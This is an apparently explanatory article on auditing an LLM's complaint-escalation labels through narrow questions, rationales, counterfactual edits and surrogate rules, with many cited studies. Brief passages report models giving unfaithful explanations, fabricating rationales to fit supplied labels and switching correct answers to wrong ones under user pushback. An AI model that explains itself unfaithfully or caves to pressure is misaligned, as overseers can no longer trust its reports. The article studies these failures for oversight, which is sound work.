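No one seems to have published a repeat of this three-way comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the figures describe one model that is now several generations old. Newer papers still use parts of the design. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps to see which ones affect the answer, on tasks such as arithmetic and logical deduction. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) measures how often a model adopts an answer hinted at in the prompt, with and without a chain of thought, but doesn't test decomposition.

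Newer reasoning models may also fail in ways the 2023 tests would miss. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which a user keeps disputing a model's correct answer. In the most common failure among models that reason well, the chain of thought stayed correct to the end but the final answer switched to a wrong one. The paper notes that single-exchange tests cannot detect this. If this also happened at recomposition, sound sub-answers would not guarantee a sound conclusion.

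### When every question carries the whole letter

The protection against bias in the 2023 result might carry over to a diagnosis of existing labels, but the rest of the result does not. The truncation and corruption tests measure whether a final answer depends on the steps the model wrote before it, and here the model had labelled the letters before anyone asked the narrow questions.

As Radhakrishnan and colleagues note, isolation makes a biasing feature less influential only if the sub-questions do not contain that feature. "When was the band Paramore formed?" meets this condition because it leaves out the user's suggestion and everything else in the original message. But "Does the letter mention legal action by the writer, or does it not?" makes no sense without the letter, which includes the insults. A fresh context therefore removes the broad question, the label and the other answers,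 but the letter's tone can still affect the answer about legal action.

The company could go further and pass on only the relevant passage. It would first ask the model to copy out every sentence that might describe an injury. Then, in a separate call, it would give the model only those sentences and ask whether they report an injury. For example, a letter might read: "The cabinet came off the wall while my daughter was doing her homework. She needed six stitches. You people are useless." The second call would include the sentence about the stitches but not the insult.

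It would also lack the context about the daughter and the cabinet, and such context matters more in other letters. A reader can tell that "It has happened to him again" reports an injury only if they know what happened before. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a similar problem when their model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them instead of fixing them. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested models on splitting text into single facts, using 635 human-written examples. The models did worse when they skipped rewriting each statement to stand alone, or when the prompt left that rewriting implicit. They did best with an explicit rewriting step followed by splitting one sentence at a time.

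Rewriting brings back some of the original problem, though, because the model has to read the whole letter to do it. It might change "He was hurt" to "The customer's son suffered a serious injury" in an angry letter and to something milder in a calm one. Copying sentences word for word avoids this, but the model still reads the whole letter before choosing which sentences to copy. If hostility makes the model more likely to treat a sentence as a threat, it may copy "I will take this further" from a rude letter but omit it from a polite one.

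Some answers can't come from a single passage. A "no" to the injury question depends on the whole letter, so if the first call returns no sentences, it has in effect answered the question. A customer may threaten to sue on the first page and withdraw the threat on the third, and an extract may catch only one of these. Disputed sums may be scattered over several paragraphs. Extracts also can't separate the threat from the insult in "my lawyer is going to bury you idiots", because both are in the same sentence.

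For these reasons, extraction works better as a check than as the normal procedure. The company could run it on about 40 letters, half of them abusive, and compare the answers with those based on the whole letters. A person would then read every letter for which the two answers differ, since the extract may have left out something important. If the whole-letter answers falsely report injuries, mostly for the abusive letters, then tone is affecting the answers to the injury question.

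### Accuracy, cost and a working rule

Recent evidence shows no consistent gain in accuracy from asking the questions separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three current low-priced models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judge 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Each model judged the texts once with a separate request for every criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. They compared each model's verdicts with human labels on nine sets of texts, which gave 27 comparisons between the two modes.

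In 16 of these, accuracy was the same to within five points, and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, judging the whole rubric at once raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about six points on a set of essays by language learners. It lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on a set of long answers to questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant after Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for the number of comparisons.

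Individual verdicts did differ between the two modes, on 24.3% of the judgments for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on about a tenth of the texts, 13.8% of Luna's verdicts changed, 12.1% of DeepSeek's and 7.4% of Gemini's. On those texts, changing the mode altered more verdicts than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The two modes ran eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model might account for part of the difference.

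The two modes can be equally accurate but differ in how useful they are for diagnosis. Two sets of answers can contain the same number of errors while only one set's errors are biased toward the overall impression of the letter, and that bias misleads a surrogate rule. The case for separate contexts therefore rests on the reduction in halo that Sunkavalli found and on the 29.1 points that decomposition in one context lost when the model was given a suggestion. The first result comes from an exploratory test and the second from an old model, but both favour separate contexts, which are also cheap to run.

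Asking about each criterion separately took Rao and Callison-Burch 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Much of the cost came from the reasoning and explanations, which the models had to write for every criterion either way. Caching also lowered the cost for Luna and DeepSeek, because providers charge less for the opening of a prompt when it matches a recent one. For a model that answers in one word, the cost would rise more nearly in proportion to the number of requests. The separate requests cost between about $0.40 and $4 per thousand, depending on the model.

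Reordering the prompt can lower the cost further. In that study, each request gave the criterion before the text, so the cache covered little more than the standard instructions at the top, and the researchers paid for nearly every text again with each criterion. If the company puts the letter first and the question last, all five requests about a letter begin identically, and the provider may be able to reuse the letter along with the instructions.

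It is reasonable to ask each narrow question in its own context, with the letter, the question and its definitions but no mention of escalation. For the complaint letters, that takes 1,000 calls. If the company can't afford that many, it can put the five narrow questions in one prompt, still without the broad question, and make 200 calls. It should then ask the five questions separately for 40 of the letters (200 more calls) and rerun the combined prompt on the same 40 (40 more calls). If the separate answers differ from the original combined answers clearly more often than the rerun answers do, the company should make the remaining 800 separate calls.

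## Requiring a reason with each answer

Asking the five narrow questions separately gives the company 1,000 one-word answers. A "yes" to the question about legal action doesn't show whether the model found a threat to sue or mistook an angry remark for one. If the model also has to quote the letter and explain its answer, a person can catch many such mistakes. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and asking for it can change the answer.

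### A template with four fields

The prompt gives the letter, then the question, its definitions and the instructions in the table below. The last column shows an invented reply to "Does the letter mention legal action by the writer, or does it not?" The letter is also invented: "The heater I bought from you for $340 scorched our carpet on its second day. I have called twice, and the man on your helpline is an idiot. If I hear nothing by Friday, I won't let this rest."

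| Field | Instruction | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Write "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", following the definitions. | Yes |
| Passage | Copy word for word the sentence in the letter that best supports the answer, or write "none". | "If I hear nothing by Friday, I won't let this rest." |
| Reason | Explain in one sentence how the passage leads to the answer under the definitions. | The writer threatens to take the company to court unless it replies by Friday. |
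| Smallest change | Give the smallest edit to the letter that would turn a "yes" into a "no", or any other answer into a "yes". | Replace "I won't let this rest" with "I will leave a bad review". |

The invented answer is wrong because the company's definitions require "cannot tell" when a threat is vague. You can see the mistake in the reason field, which mentions a court when the quoted sentence does not. In general, this field shows where the model has misread a definition or added something to the letter.

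The answer field allows only three replies, so a program can count them and flag any reply that doesn't answer the question. The operator can also check whether the extra fields changed an answer by comparing it with the earlier one-word answer to the same question.

A program can check whether the passage appears word for word in the letter, which catches invented quotations and quotations from the wrong text. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which tested models on classifying speakers from what they said, reports one run in which 76% of the reasons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet referred to the worked example in the prompt instead of the text being classified. Three other models did not do this with the same prompt. The complaint prompt could cause the same error, since its definitions include sample phrases such as "I will take this further".

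A genuine passage may be plausible but not faithful, meaning that it looks like a good reason for the answer but isn't what led the model to it. *Mind the Gap* tested counterfactual explanations and explanations that pick out parts of the input on three classification tasks. Both kinds largely agreed with human judgment, but a gap remained between the models' apparent and actual reasoning. When the answer is "no", there is usually no passage to check, so a person has to read the whole letter.

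Only the "smallest change" field contains a testable prediction about the model's behaviour. The operator can make that edit, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

### Reasons before and after the label

The company could also ask the model to give a reason for the broad decision. It then matters whether the reason comes before or after the label.

A reason can shape the label only if the model writes it before the label. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked models to rate how plausible an answer was, with and without an argument written by another language model. Arguments for the answer raised many of the ratings, and arguments against it lowered them considerably. People's ratings moved in the same directions. A model's own reason could well have a similar effect on the label that follows it, so the reason may not explain the label already recorded.

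A reason written after the label may be accurate, but models also write reasons to fit labels they did not choose. When *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) supplied a wrong label and asked for a rationale, the resulting rationales were redundant and muddled, and they misinterpreted the input to support the label.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that seeing a label led language models acting as judges to rewrite their explanations heavily, even when their verdict stayed the same. Some of that may have been ordinary rewording, since models rarely explain anything twice in the same words. The share of new text that argued for the label shown is more telling. It was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B but no more than 0.10 for three of the other models.

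Reasoning models complicate the distinction because they write a chain of thought before their visible reply. Even if the label comes first in the reply, it follows reasoning that the operator may not be able to read.

The narrow questions are a simpler case because there is no earlier decision to preserve. The company can try both orders on a few dozen letters and keep the one whose answers more often match a person's reading.

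### Taking the label and the reason from the same steps

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tried to avoid choosing between the two orders. They trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers whose logic they knew in full. One classifier was a decision tree for a fictional mortgage review procedure, which they designed by hand and applied to real applications from 2022. The tree checks one condition at a time, such as whether the loan exceeds 79% of the property's value or whether the applicant earns less than $110,000, and ends in "issued" or "not issued".

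Each model first wrote the results of these checks as a short code, such as "1,0,0,0,1". Cahlik and colleagues then put the code into two separate requests, one for the decision and one for an explanation in full sentences, so that neither could influence the other. For comparison, they trained the same models to give decisions and explanations without the code. They repeated the experiment with a randomly generated decision tree, seven levels deep, that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. Each test used 200 cases, and the table gives the range across the five models in percent.

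| | Mortgage tree, no code | Mortgage tree, shared code | Number tree, no code | Number tree, shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision is correct | 81.0–86.5 | 97.0–100 | 45.0–52.0 | 71.5–87.5 |
| Explanation ends in the correct class | 93.5–99.0 | 97.0–100 | 97.5–99.5 | 71.5–87.5 |
| Decision and explanation agree | 82.0–87.5 | 100 | 43.5–50.5 | 99.5–100 |

Without the code, the models nearly always explained the number tree correctly, but their decisions were no better than chance. Evidently they did not apply the rules when asked only for a decision, though they could work through them when asked for an explanation. An operator who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the decisions.

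With the shared code, the explanations of the number tree became less accurate because they repeated the errors in the decisions, as faithful explanations should. Cahlik and colleagues also flipped random entries in the codes that Llama 3 8B had written, much as the corruption test inserts mistakes into a chain of thought. Almost all the changes appeared in both the decision and the explanation.

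The agreement came from training on 2,000 cases that included the correct intermediate steps, which the company does not have for its letters. The company could use the design for a new classifier, but the model that produced the 80 escalations wrote no code on which to base an explanation.

### How asking for reasons changes the decision

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) reports an early measurement of this effect. Goli and Singh asked GPT-4, in 22 languages, to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years after that. One prompt told the model that there was "no need to explain your choice". The other told it to think step by step and explain its decision, and the model typically listed considerations such as uncertainty, other uses for the money and urgent needs before it chose. GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time with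 the first prompt and 34.5% of the time with the second.

Goli and Singh also estimated the yearly discount rate δ that the choices implied. In their model, a reward *r* that arrives in *d* months has a present value of

$$\frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

The estimates implied that GPT-4 valued a token due in a year at about a third of a token now when it wasn't asked for reasons, and at a little over two-fifths when it was. People in comparable experiments were more patient still, so asking for reasons brought the model's choices closer to theirs. Giving reasons can change people's choices too. Goli and Singh cite several studies of this, including one from 1991 by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler.

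Newer models differ in how much their choices shift when they are asked for an explanation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between risky options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. They repeated each request 10 times and measured how much the share of choices for an option varied among the three prompts. It varied a lot for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but much less for reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, possibly because reasoning models work through the problem whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation. More explanation did not always make the choices more rational, since the models typically came closest to maximizing the expected payoff when they gave a single sentence.

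Putting the label first does not prevent the shift. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) studied a model that names a cell's type from a list of its genes, ranked by how active they are. When they asked for a rationale after the label, the wording of the label changed for 30.5% of 2,000 cells, and the cell type itself changed for 18.2%. The label was the first line of the reply, so the rationale could not have influenced it, and the request in the prompt must have caused the changes, apart from any ordinary variation between runs. This model is specialized, and a general-purpose one may shift less on complaint letters.

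The company can measure the shift on its own letters. It runs the original broad prompt again on all 200, then runs it with a request for reasons added, and compares both sets of labels with those on file. The rerun without that request shows how many labels change by chance.

Suppose 8 labels change on the plain rerun and 30 change with reasons, and 4 letters are in both groups. Then 26 letters change only with reasons and 4 only on the plain rerun. If asking for reasons made no difference, each of these 30 letters would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 trials.

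The company should count the labels that changed, not just compare the totals. If 15 letters lose their escalation and 15 others gain one, the total is still 80. The company should also read the letters whose labels changed. If most of them are abusive, asking for reasons has probably changed how much tone affects the label, which is one of the things the company wanted to measure. In that case, the company should still try to explain the labels on file, and use the new reasons mainly to come up with further narrow questions.

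### Testing the smallest change

A self-generated counterfactual is a version of the input that a model has edited to change its own answer. It is valid if the model does give a different answer when it sees the edited text. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets and found that validity varied widely from task to task. Results also changed when the original answer was still in the conversation, so the edited text needs to be tested in a separate context.

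Validity alone is weak evidence of what the answer depended on, because a large enough edit will reverse almost any answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the edits were as small as possible. Each case had only two to four properties, such as a person's age and education, and the model had to use them to predict whether the person earned over $50,000. They had each model label every possible combination, so they knew the smallest edit that would reverse any given answer.

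When the prompt did not ask for a small edit, the seven models usually proposed edits that were valid but larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 had to change a house's features so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and 10,000 square feet. That edit reverses the answer but doesn't show whether the number of bedrooms affected it.

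When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest valid edit in only 14.9% of cases. Random variation does not explain the failures, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers before choosing an edit only raised its validity on the house data from 21.4% to 23.3%.

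These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger models do better on validity. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With the basic prompt, the smallest Qwen model reversed its verdict on 17% of the film reviews and the largest on 94%. But film reviews are an easy case, since replacing "dull" with "engaging" is often enough to reverse the verdict.

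One experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues is directly relevant to the template, which asks for a passage and a reason before the smallest change. They had the models list the words that caused the label and then edit only those words. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, this produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked. They also report that it made the edits less faithful, though this is clearer for some models than others. Compared with the basic prompt, the share of edits that reversed the verdict rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine, and those nine included both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. Asking for a passage and a reason first may therefore make the proposed edit look more sensible without making it more likely to reverse the verdict.

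The edit can also come first and help the model choose its passage. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B named the words in a review that mattered most to their verdict. In one method, the model first rewrote the review to get the opposite verdict, checked that the verdict had changed, and then chose the words using both versions. To score the choice, the researchers masked those words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and counted how often its verdict changed.

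This method matched direct questioning in 5 of 16 comparisons and beat it in the other 11, by one to eight percentage points. With 100 reviews per dataset, each point is one review. The scoring also gives credit too easily, because a model can fill a gap left by a neutral word with something damning. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how often that happens, but the paper has none. The gains seem too small to justify the extra calls for the complaint letters.

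The smallest-change field is still worth keeping if the company tests what the model writes in it. For the heater letter, the company would replace "I won't let this rest" with "I will leave a bad review" and ask the legal question again in a new conversation. If the answer is still "yes", something else in the letter must be enough to produce it, possibly the remark about the man on the helpline. If the answer changes to "no", the quoted threat probably affected it, though the new mention of a review might also have contributed. Retesting every answer once would double the number of calls, so the company could begin with 40 letters.

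The same field can go into the broad prompt, where overshooting is a bigger problem. When asked what would stop an escalation, the model might remove the injury, the legal threat and the insults all at once. The label would almost certainly change, but the company would not learn which of the three had mattered. To find out, the company has to write its own edits, removing one thing at a time.

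## Checking whether the answers reproduce the decision

The company now has 200 labels and a set of answers to the narrow questions for each letter. It can check whether a simple rule predicts the labels from the answers. If no simple rule predicts them well, the questions have probably missed something that the model responds to. If one does, the company has a short account of how the model sorts complaints, which it can then test.

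### From answers to a rule

The fitting program needs numbers, so "yes" becomes 1 and "no" becomes 0. ICE-T, by Muric and colleagues, codes "unknown", its equivalent of "cannot tell", as 0.5. That makes sense for an unstated price, which is either above $500 or not. It makes less sense for "I will take this further", which might affect the model as much as a named lawyer would, or not at all. For diagnosis, it is safer to give each question a second number that is 1 for "cannot tell" and 0 otherwise, if more than a handful of letters got that answer.

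Logistic regression is a standard way to combine the numbers. For the four main questions, leaving "cannot tell" aside, the formula is

$$P(\text{escalate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + b_4x_4$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> are the coded answers about injury, legal action, the disputed sum and abuse. Each weight *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>4</sub> shows how strongly a "yes" to the matching question pushes the prediction toward "escalate", and *b*<sub>0</sub> is the value of *z* for a letter with four "no" answers. The program chooses the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that a few odd letters can't produce an extreme weight. The rule predicts "escalate" when the probability is above one half, that is, when *z* is above zero.

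A small decision tree is the main alternative to the formula. It uses the answer to one question at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a label. Trees are convenient when the effect of one factor depends on another. If abuse mattered only in letters without an injury, a tree could use the abuse answer only on the "no injury" branch, whereas the formula would need an extra term for the combination. The company should limit the tree to two or three levels, because a tree with enough branches can memorise the letters.

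### The rule for the complaint letters

Suppose the company's policy tells staff to escalate complaints that report an injury or threaten legal action. The obvious first rule is "escalate if injury or legal threat", with "cannot tell" counted as "no". The table compares this rule with two others.

| Rule | Labels matched, of 200 | Escalated letters caught, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "do not escalate" | 120 (60%) | 0 |
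| Injury or legal threat | 170 (85%) | 54 |
| Injury, legal threat or abusive tone | 188 (94%) | 78 |

The first row is the majority-class baseline, which gives every letter the more common label. The other rules' fidelity has to be judged against the baseline's, which can be high when one label is rare. If the model had escalated only 10 of the 200 letters, the baseline would have had a fidelity of 95%. The last column is useful for the same reason. It shows that the policy rule misses a third of the escalations, even though it matches 85% of the labels.

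The 30 letters that the policy rule gets wrong are the most informative. The model escalated 26 of them although the rule did not, and 24 of those 26 are abusive. Of the 116 letters that neither the model nor the rule escalated, only 6 are abusive. A property that is common among the rule's errors but rare among similar letters it gets right is a good candidate for a factor the rule omits. The company already had answers about abuse and could count them. If it had never asked about abuse, someone reading the 26 letters together would probably have noticed the insults.

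Adding "or abusive tone" makes the rule escalate 30 more letters. The model had escalated 24 of these, so they now match. It had not escalated the other 6, so they no longer match. The new total is 170 + 24 − 6 = 188 matches.

Logistic regression finds the same pattern in the 142 letters with neither an injury nor a legal threat, using abuse as the only question. The model escalated 2 of the 112 polite letters, so *b*<sub>0</sub> is the natural logarithm of 2/110, or about −4.0. It escalated 24 of the 30 abusive letters, so the weight for abuse is about 5.4 if the program applies no penalty. A polite letter then has *z* = −4.0 and a 2% probability of escalation, and an abusive one has *z* = 1.4 and a probability of 80%. The company should also add the decoy question about the order number to the regression; its weight should be far smaller than the one for abuse.

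Any rule based on these three answers would leave at least 8 of the 12 remaining misses, because it must treat letters with identical answers the same way. The 30 abusive letters with no injury or legal threat all have the same answers, but the model escalated 24 and left 6, so any rule misses at least 6. The 112 polite letters also share the same answers, and the model escalated 2 of them, so any rule misses at least 2 more. Removing these 8 misses would require another question, unless they are due to chance.

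Chance could explain many of them. If a plain rerun of the broad prompt changes 8 of the 200 labels, as in the earlier example, then even a rule that always gave each letter's more likely label would miss roughly four to eight of the labels on file. The company should therefore rerun the broad prompt several times on the 12 letters before looking for a new factor. It can learn little from a letter that the model escalates on half the runs, but should closely read any that the model escalates every time despite the absence of injury, threat or insult.

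The figure of 188 also somewhat overstates how well the rule would do on new letters, because the company added abuse as a condition after looking at the same letters. Someone who tries enough extra conditions will eventually find one that fits by chance. A fair test uses held-out cases, which play no part in choosing the questions or fitting the rule. The company could run the broad prompt and the five narrow questions on 100 more letters, which takes 600 calls, and score both rules on them without changing either. If it has no more letters, it can divide the 200 into five groups of 40, fit the regression on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. This second method is fair only if the questions were chosen without using those letters.

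### The model's labels or the correct ones

A surrogate rule has to match the model's labels, including the wrong ones. If the company instead fitted the rule to the labels of a manager who would not have escalated the 24 abusive letters, it might get a better classifier. But the rule would no longer include abuse, so the company would miss the finding it most needed, that abuse leads the model to escalate letters.

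The mistake is easy to overlook because the two kinds of rule can have almost the same fidelity. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this on real classifiers in *J-Miner*. They trained a separate copy of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of six two-way tasks: spotting spam, toxicity, sarcasm and formal language, and judging sentiment in short posts and in film reviews. They then tried to reproduce each copy's decisions with a short rule.

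They took their variables from the classifier's internal states. At a range of layers, they translated the state at each position in the text into the three vocabulary words that best matched it. For each text, they recorded which words appeared anywhere in these translations. They ranked the words by how much more often they appeared for one predicted label than for the other, then used the top 16 in a logistic regression fitted to the classifier's own predictions. These steps used between 1,194 and 2,400 texts per task. They then tested the regression by using it to predict the classifier's labels for 300 or 600 new texts.

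With one variable, the rules matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average. Two variables raised this to 81.1% and 16 to 88.8%, while the majority-class baseline was between 50.0% and 57.2%. The 16-variable rules ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Rules built the same way from 16 words that occurred in the text averaged 71.7%. In a search of every pair of internal variables, the best pairs matched 84.5% of the decisions they were chosen on, but 82.1% of new ones. Testing on held-out texts matters because of this drop, which could easily be larger with only 200 letters.

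When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels, average fidelity hardly changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%. The classifiers were right on most texts, so a rule that matched the correct label usually matched the classifier's prediction too. The label and the prediction differ only where the classifier is wrong. On the 281 new texts that the classifiers got wrong, the rules fitted to their predictions reproduced 186 of the errors and the refitted rules reproduced 179. The difference may be small because both sets of rules used variables chosen to predict the classifiers. Both rates are around 65%, far below the overall fidelity of nearly 89%. An operator with correct labels for some cases should report fidelity on the model's errors separately, since these are often the decisions that prompted the investigation.

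*J-Miner* explains an existing decision, and in that respect is the closest of these methods to what the company wants. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the company would not have if it used a commercial model over the internet. Its variables are also harder to understand than answers to questions. For the post "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable named "amazing" switched on at "soooo". On average, a variable's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable switched on.

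Wei and colleagues also fit their readable substitute to the target model's own classifications, using typical sentences as the variables. *Learning to Explain* (2025), which describes the same method, reports an average agreement of 89.6% between the substitutes and the models they explain.

ICE-T, from 2024, uses a similar method to replace the language model's own decision. Muric and colleagues tested it on 17 binary classification tasks. GPT-4 wrote four secondary questions for each task, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered them along with the broad question. Twelve tasks were criteria for admitting patients to clinical trials, judged from medical records. The others included finding unfair clauses in online contracts and sorting tweets about Catalan independence. The classifiers that combined the answers were trained to predict each dataset's correct labels, not to match the language model's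 answer to the broad question.

The results therefore measure accuracy. In two-way tasks like these, micro-F1 equals the share of correct labels. For GPT-3.5, the average micro-F1 rose from 0.683 with the broad question alone to 0.845 with ICE-T, and for GPT-4 it rose from 0.700 to 0.892. GPT-4's score on whether a patient speaks English rose from 0.233 to 0.965. The true gains are probably smaller. Muric and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier for each task and kept the one that scored best on the test documents, so those documents were not fully held out. A trained classifier also learns which label is more common, an advantage the language model didn't have when it answered the broad question directly.

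The researchers could have used the same answers for diagnosis, but they would have had to fit the classifier to GPT-4's direct labels and remove the broad question from the inputs. Otherwise, the classifier could simply copy the answer to the broad question.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the boundary between the two purposes. Its method has a language model describe situations that would lead to each outcome, such as approving or refusing a loan, and condenses these into a list of yes-or-no factors. The model then rates hypothetical combinations of these factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It rates every combination if there are at most 256, and a random 256 otherwise. Because the number that corresponds to "likely" isn't known in advance, the method alternates between estimating a number for each phrase and fitting the weights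 of a logistic formula until both stabilize. The formula also includes a weight for each pair of factors, which applies when both are present.

For a real case, the model identifies which factors the text settles. It fills in the others with plausible values 50 times, and the method averages the formula's predictions. He and colleagues tested this on five datasets covering share prices, German credit applications, common sense, planning and the order of events. With Qwen-3-32B, the method chose the correct outcome in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 73.2% when the same model gave its probability directly. Without the weights for pairs, the method's accuracy fell to 71.0%.

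The formula describes how the model rates hypothetical combinations, but He and colleagues use it to make new decisions and score them against the correct outcomes, so IDEA replaces the model's direct judgment. It can't be reproducing that judgment exactly, because two methods whose accuracy differs by 5.4 percentage points must disagree on at least 5.4% of the cases. On the share-price data, the gap was 10.5 points.

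Their check for missing factors would suit the complaint letters, though. Three credit analysts listed the factors they considered important without seeing the model's list. They named nine factors, including six of the model's seven. The three the model missed were the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of the guarantor. Adding them raised accuracy on the credit data by 2.3 points.

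### Fitting a rule to reasons the model reports

The company's questions came from several sources, including its own suspicions. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, take the factors entirely from the model and fit a separate formula for each text. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a text, states the probability of a label and gives five factors with an importance weight for each. It does this ten times.
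2. The model merges the resulting 50 factors into five and assigns them weights.
3. A program changes the weights slightly at random, 50 times. Each time, the model sees the same text with the altered weights and states a new probability.
4. A linear regression predicts the stated probability from the weights.

The result is a linear approximation of the model's behaviour near one text. It might show, for example, that giving more importance to a reviewer's remarks about the acting raises the probability of "positive". The approximation may not apply to other reviews.

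Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large on film reviews, on prompts that may or may not be controversial, and on hateful text. The formulas accounted for between 16% and 42% of the variation in the stated probabilities. The fit was generally worse when the model was nearly certain, because its stated probability then barely changed with the weights. In a second test, a language model rewrote the texts to reflect different weights, and the formulas predicted the stated probabilities for the new versions. The correlation between predicted and stated probabilities ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. Some of that correlation may just reflect differences between the texts, because a very positive review remains positive after light rewriting. However, the formulas also had smaller errors than a constant prediction.

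LAMP examines an existing model's judgments without replacing them, but it answers a narrower question than the company's. Chen and colleagues say they test whether a model behaves consistently with its stated factors, not whether those factors are causally correct. Step 3 prompts the model to use the factors according to their weights, so a good fit partly measures how well the model follows that instruction. Reweighting also cannot reveal a factor that the model never mentions.

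### Why a close match is not proof

A rule that matches 188 of 200 labels could still be wrong about what the model responds to. Suppose that 28 of the letters with no injury or legal threat demand to speak to a manager, that most of these are also abusive, and that the model escalated 22 of the 28. Replacing "or abusive tone" with "or demands a manager" gives a rule that matches 170 + 22 − 6 = 186 labels. A difference of two letters can't show which property matters. Only letters with one property and not the other could show that, and there may be very few of them.

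IDEA provides a real example of correlated factors standing in for one another. He et al. removed each factor in turn and refitted the formula. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points on the credit data, where removing employment stability caused the largest drop, 8.4 points. The average drop was smaller on the two other datasets. They attribute the small average drops partly to the remaining factors compensating. So if fidelity falls only slightly when the company drops a question, that doesn't show the factor is unimportant. A large weight may also partly reflect something else that usually accompanies the factor.

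One remedy is to invent cases in which injury, threats and insults vary independently. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits a regression to a language model's outputs over many simulated scenarios and interprets the regression weights as a description of what the model has learned. But a rule fitted to invented letters describes how the model treats those letters, which may be simpler than real ones.

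Even with a fixed set of factors, quite different rules can fit the decisions about equally well. For the toxicity classifier, Gao and colleagues' logistic formula with 16 variables matched 90.5% of decisions, and a logical expression with at most five terms matched 89.5%. Changing the variables also made little difference. Across four tasks, three ways of reading the classifier's internal states, each with its own set of 16 variables, had average fidelity of 89.9%, 90.8% and 91.7%. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports something similar for 32 medical prediction models, which a language model and a human analyst each wrote formulas to imitate. The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, but both followed the originals closely.

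The complaint letters have the same problem wherever a combination of answers is missing. If no letter in the file combines an injury with insults, a rule under which insults cancel out an injury will have the same fidelity as a rule under which they don't, even though the two rules would treat such a letter differently. The company should list the combinations that occur fewer than about five times and make no claims about them.

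*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It measures whether the models give similar predictions and, separately, whether removing the same parts of the prompt affects them similarly. For closed models, agreement on the effects of removal was lower than agreement on predictions, so a substitute that predicts a model's answers fairly well may still depend on different parts of the text.

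The model's overall impression of a letter may also influence its answers to the narrow questions, as in the halo effect. If so, the answers will predict the label better than the facts in the letter would. An experiment in *J-Miner* shows how this can raise fidelity. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate program to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. The program got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts, but the rule matched the classifier more often with the program's values (91.1%) than with the real ones (88.8%), because most of the program's errors pushed the rule toward the classifier's verdict. When the researchers also trained the program to predict that verdict, its values became less accurate overall, but fidelity rose to 93.3%.

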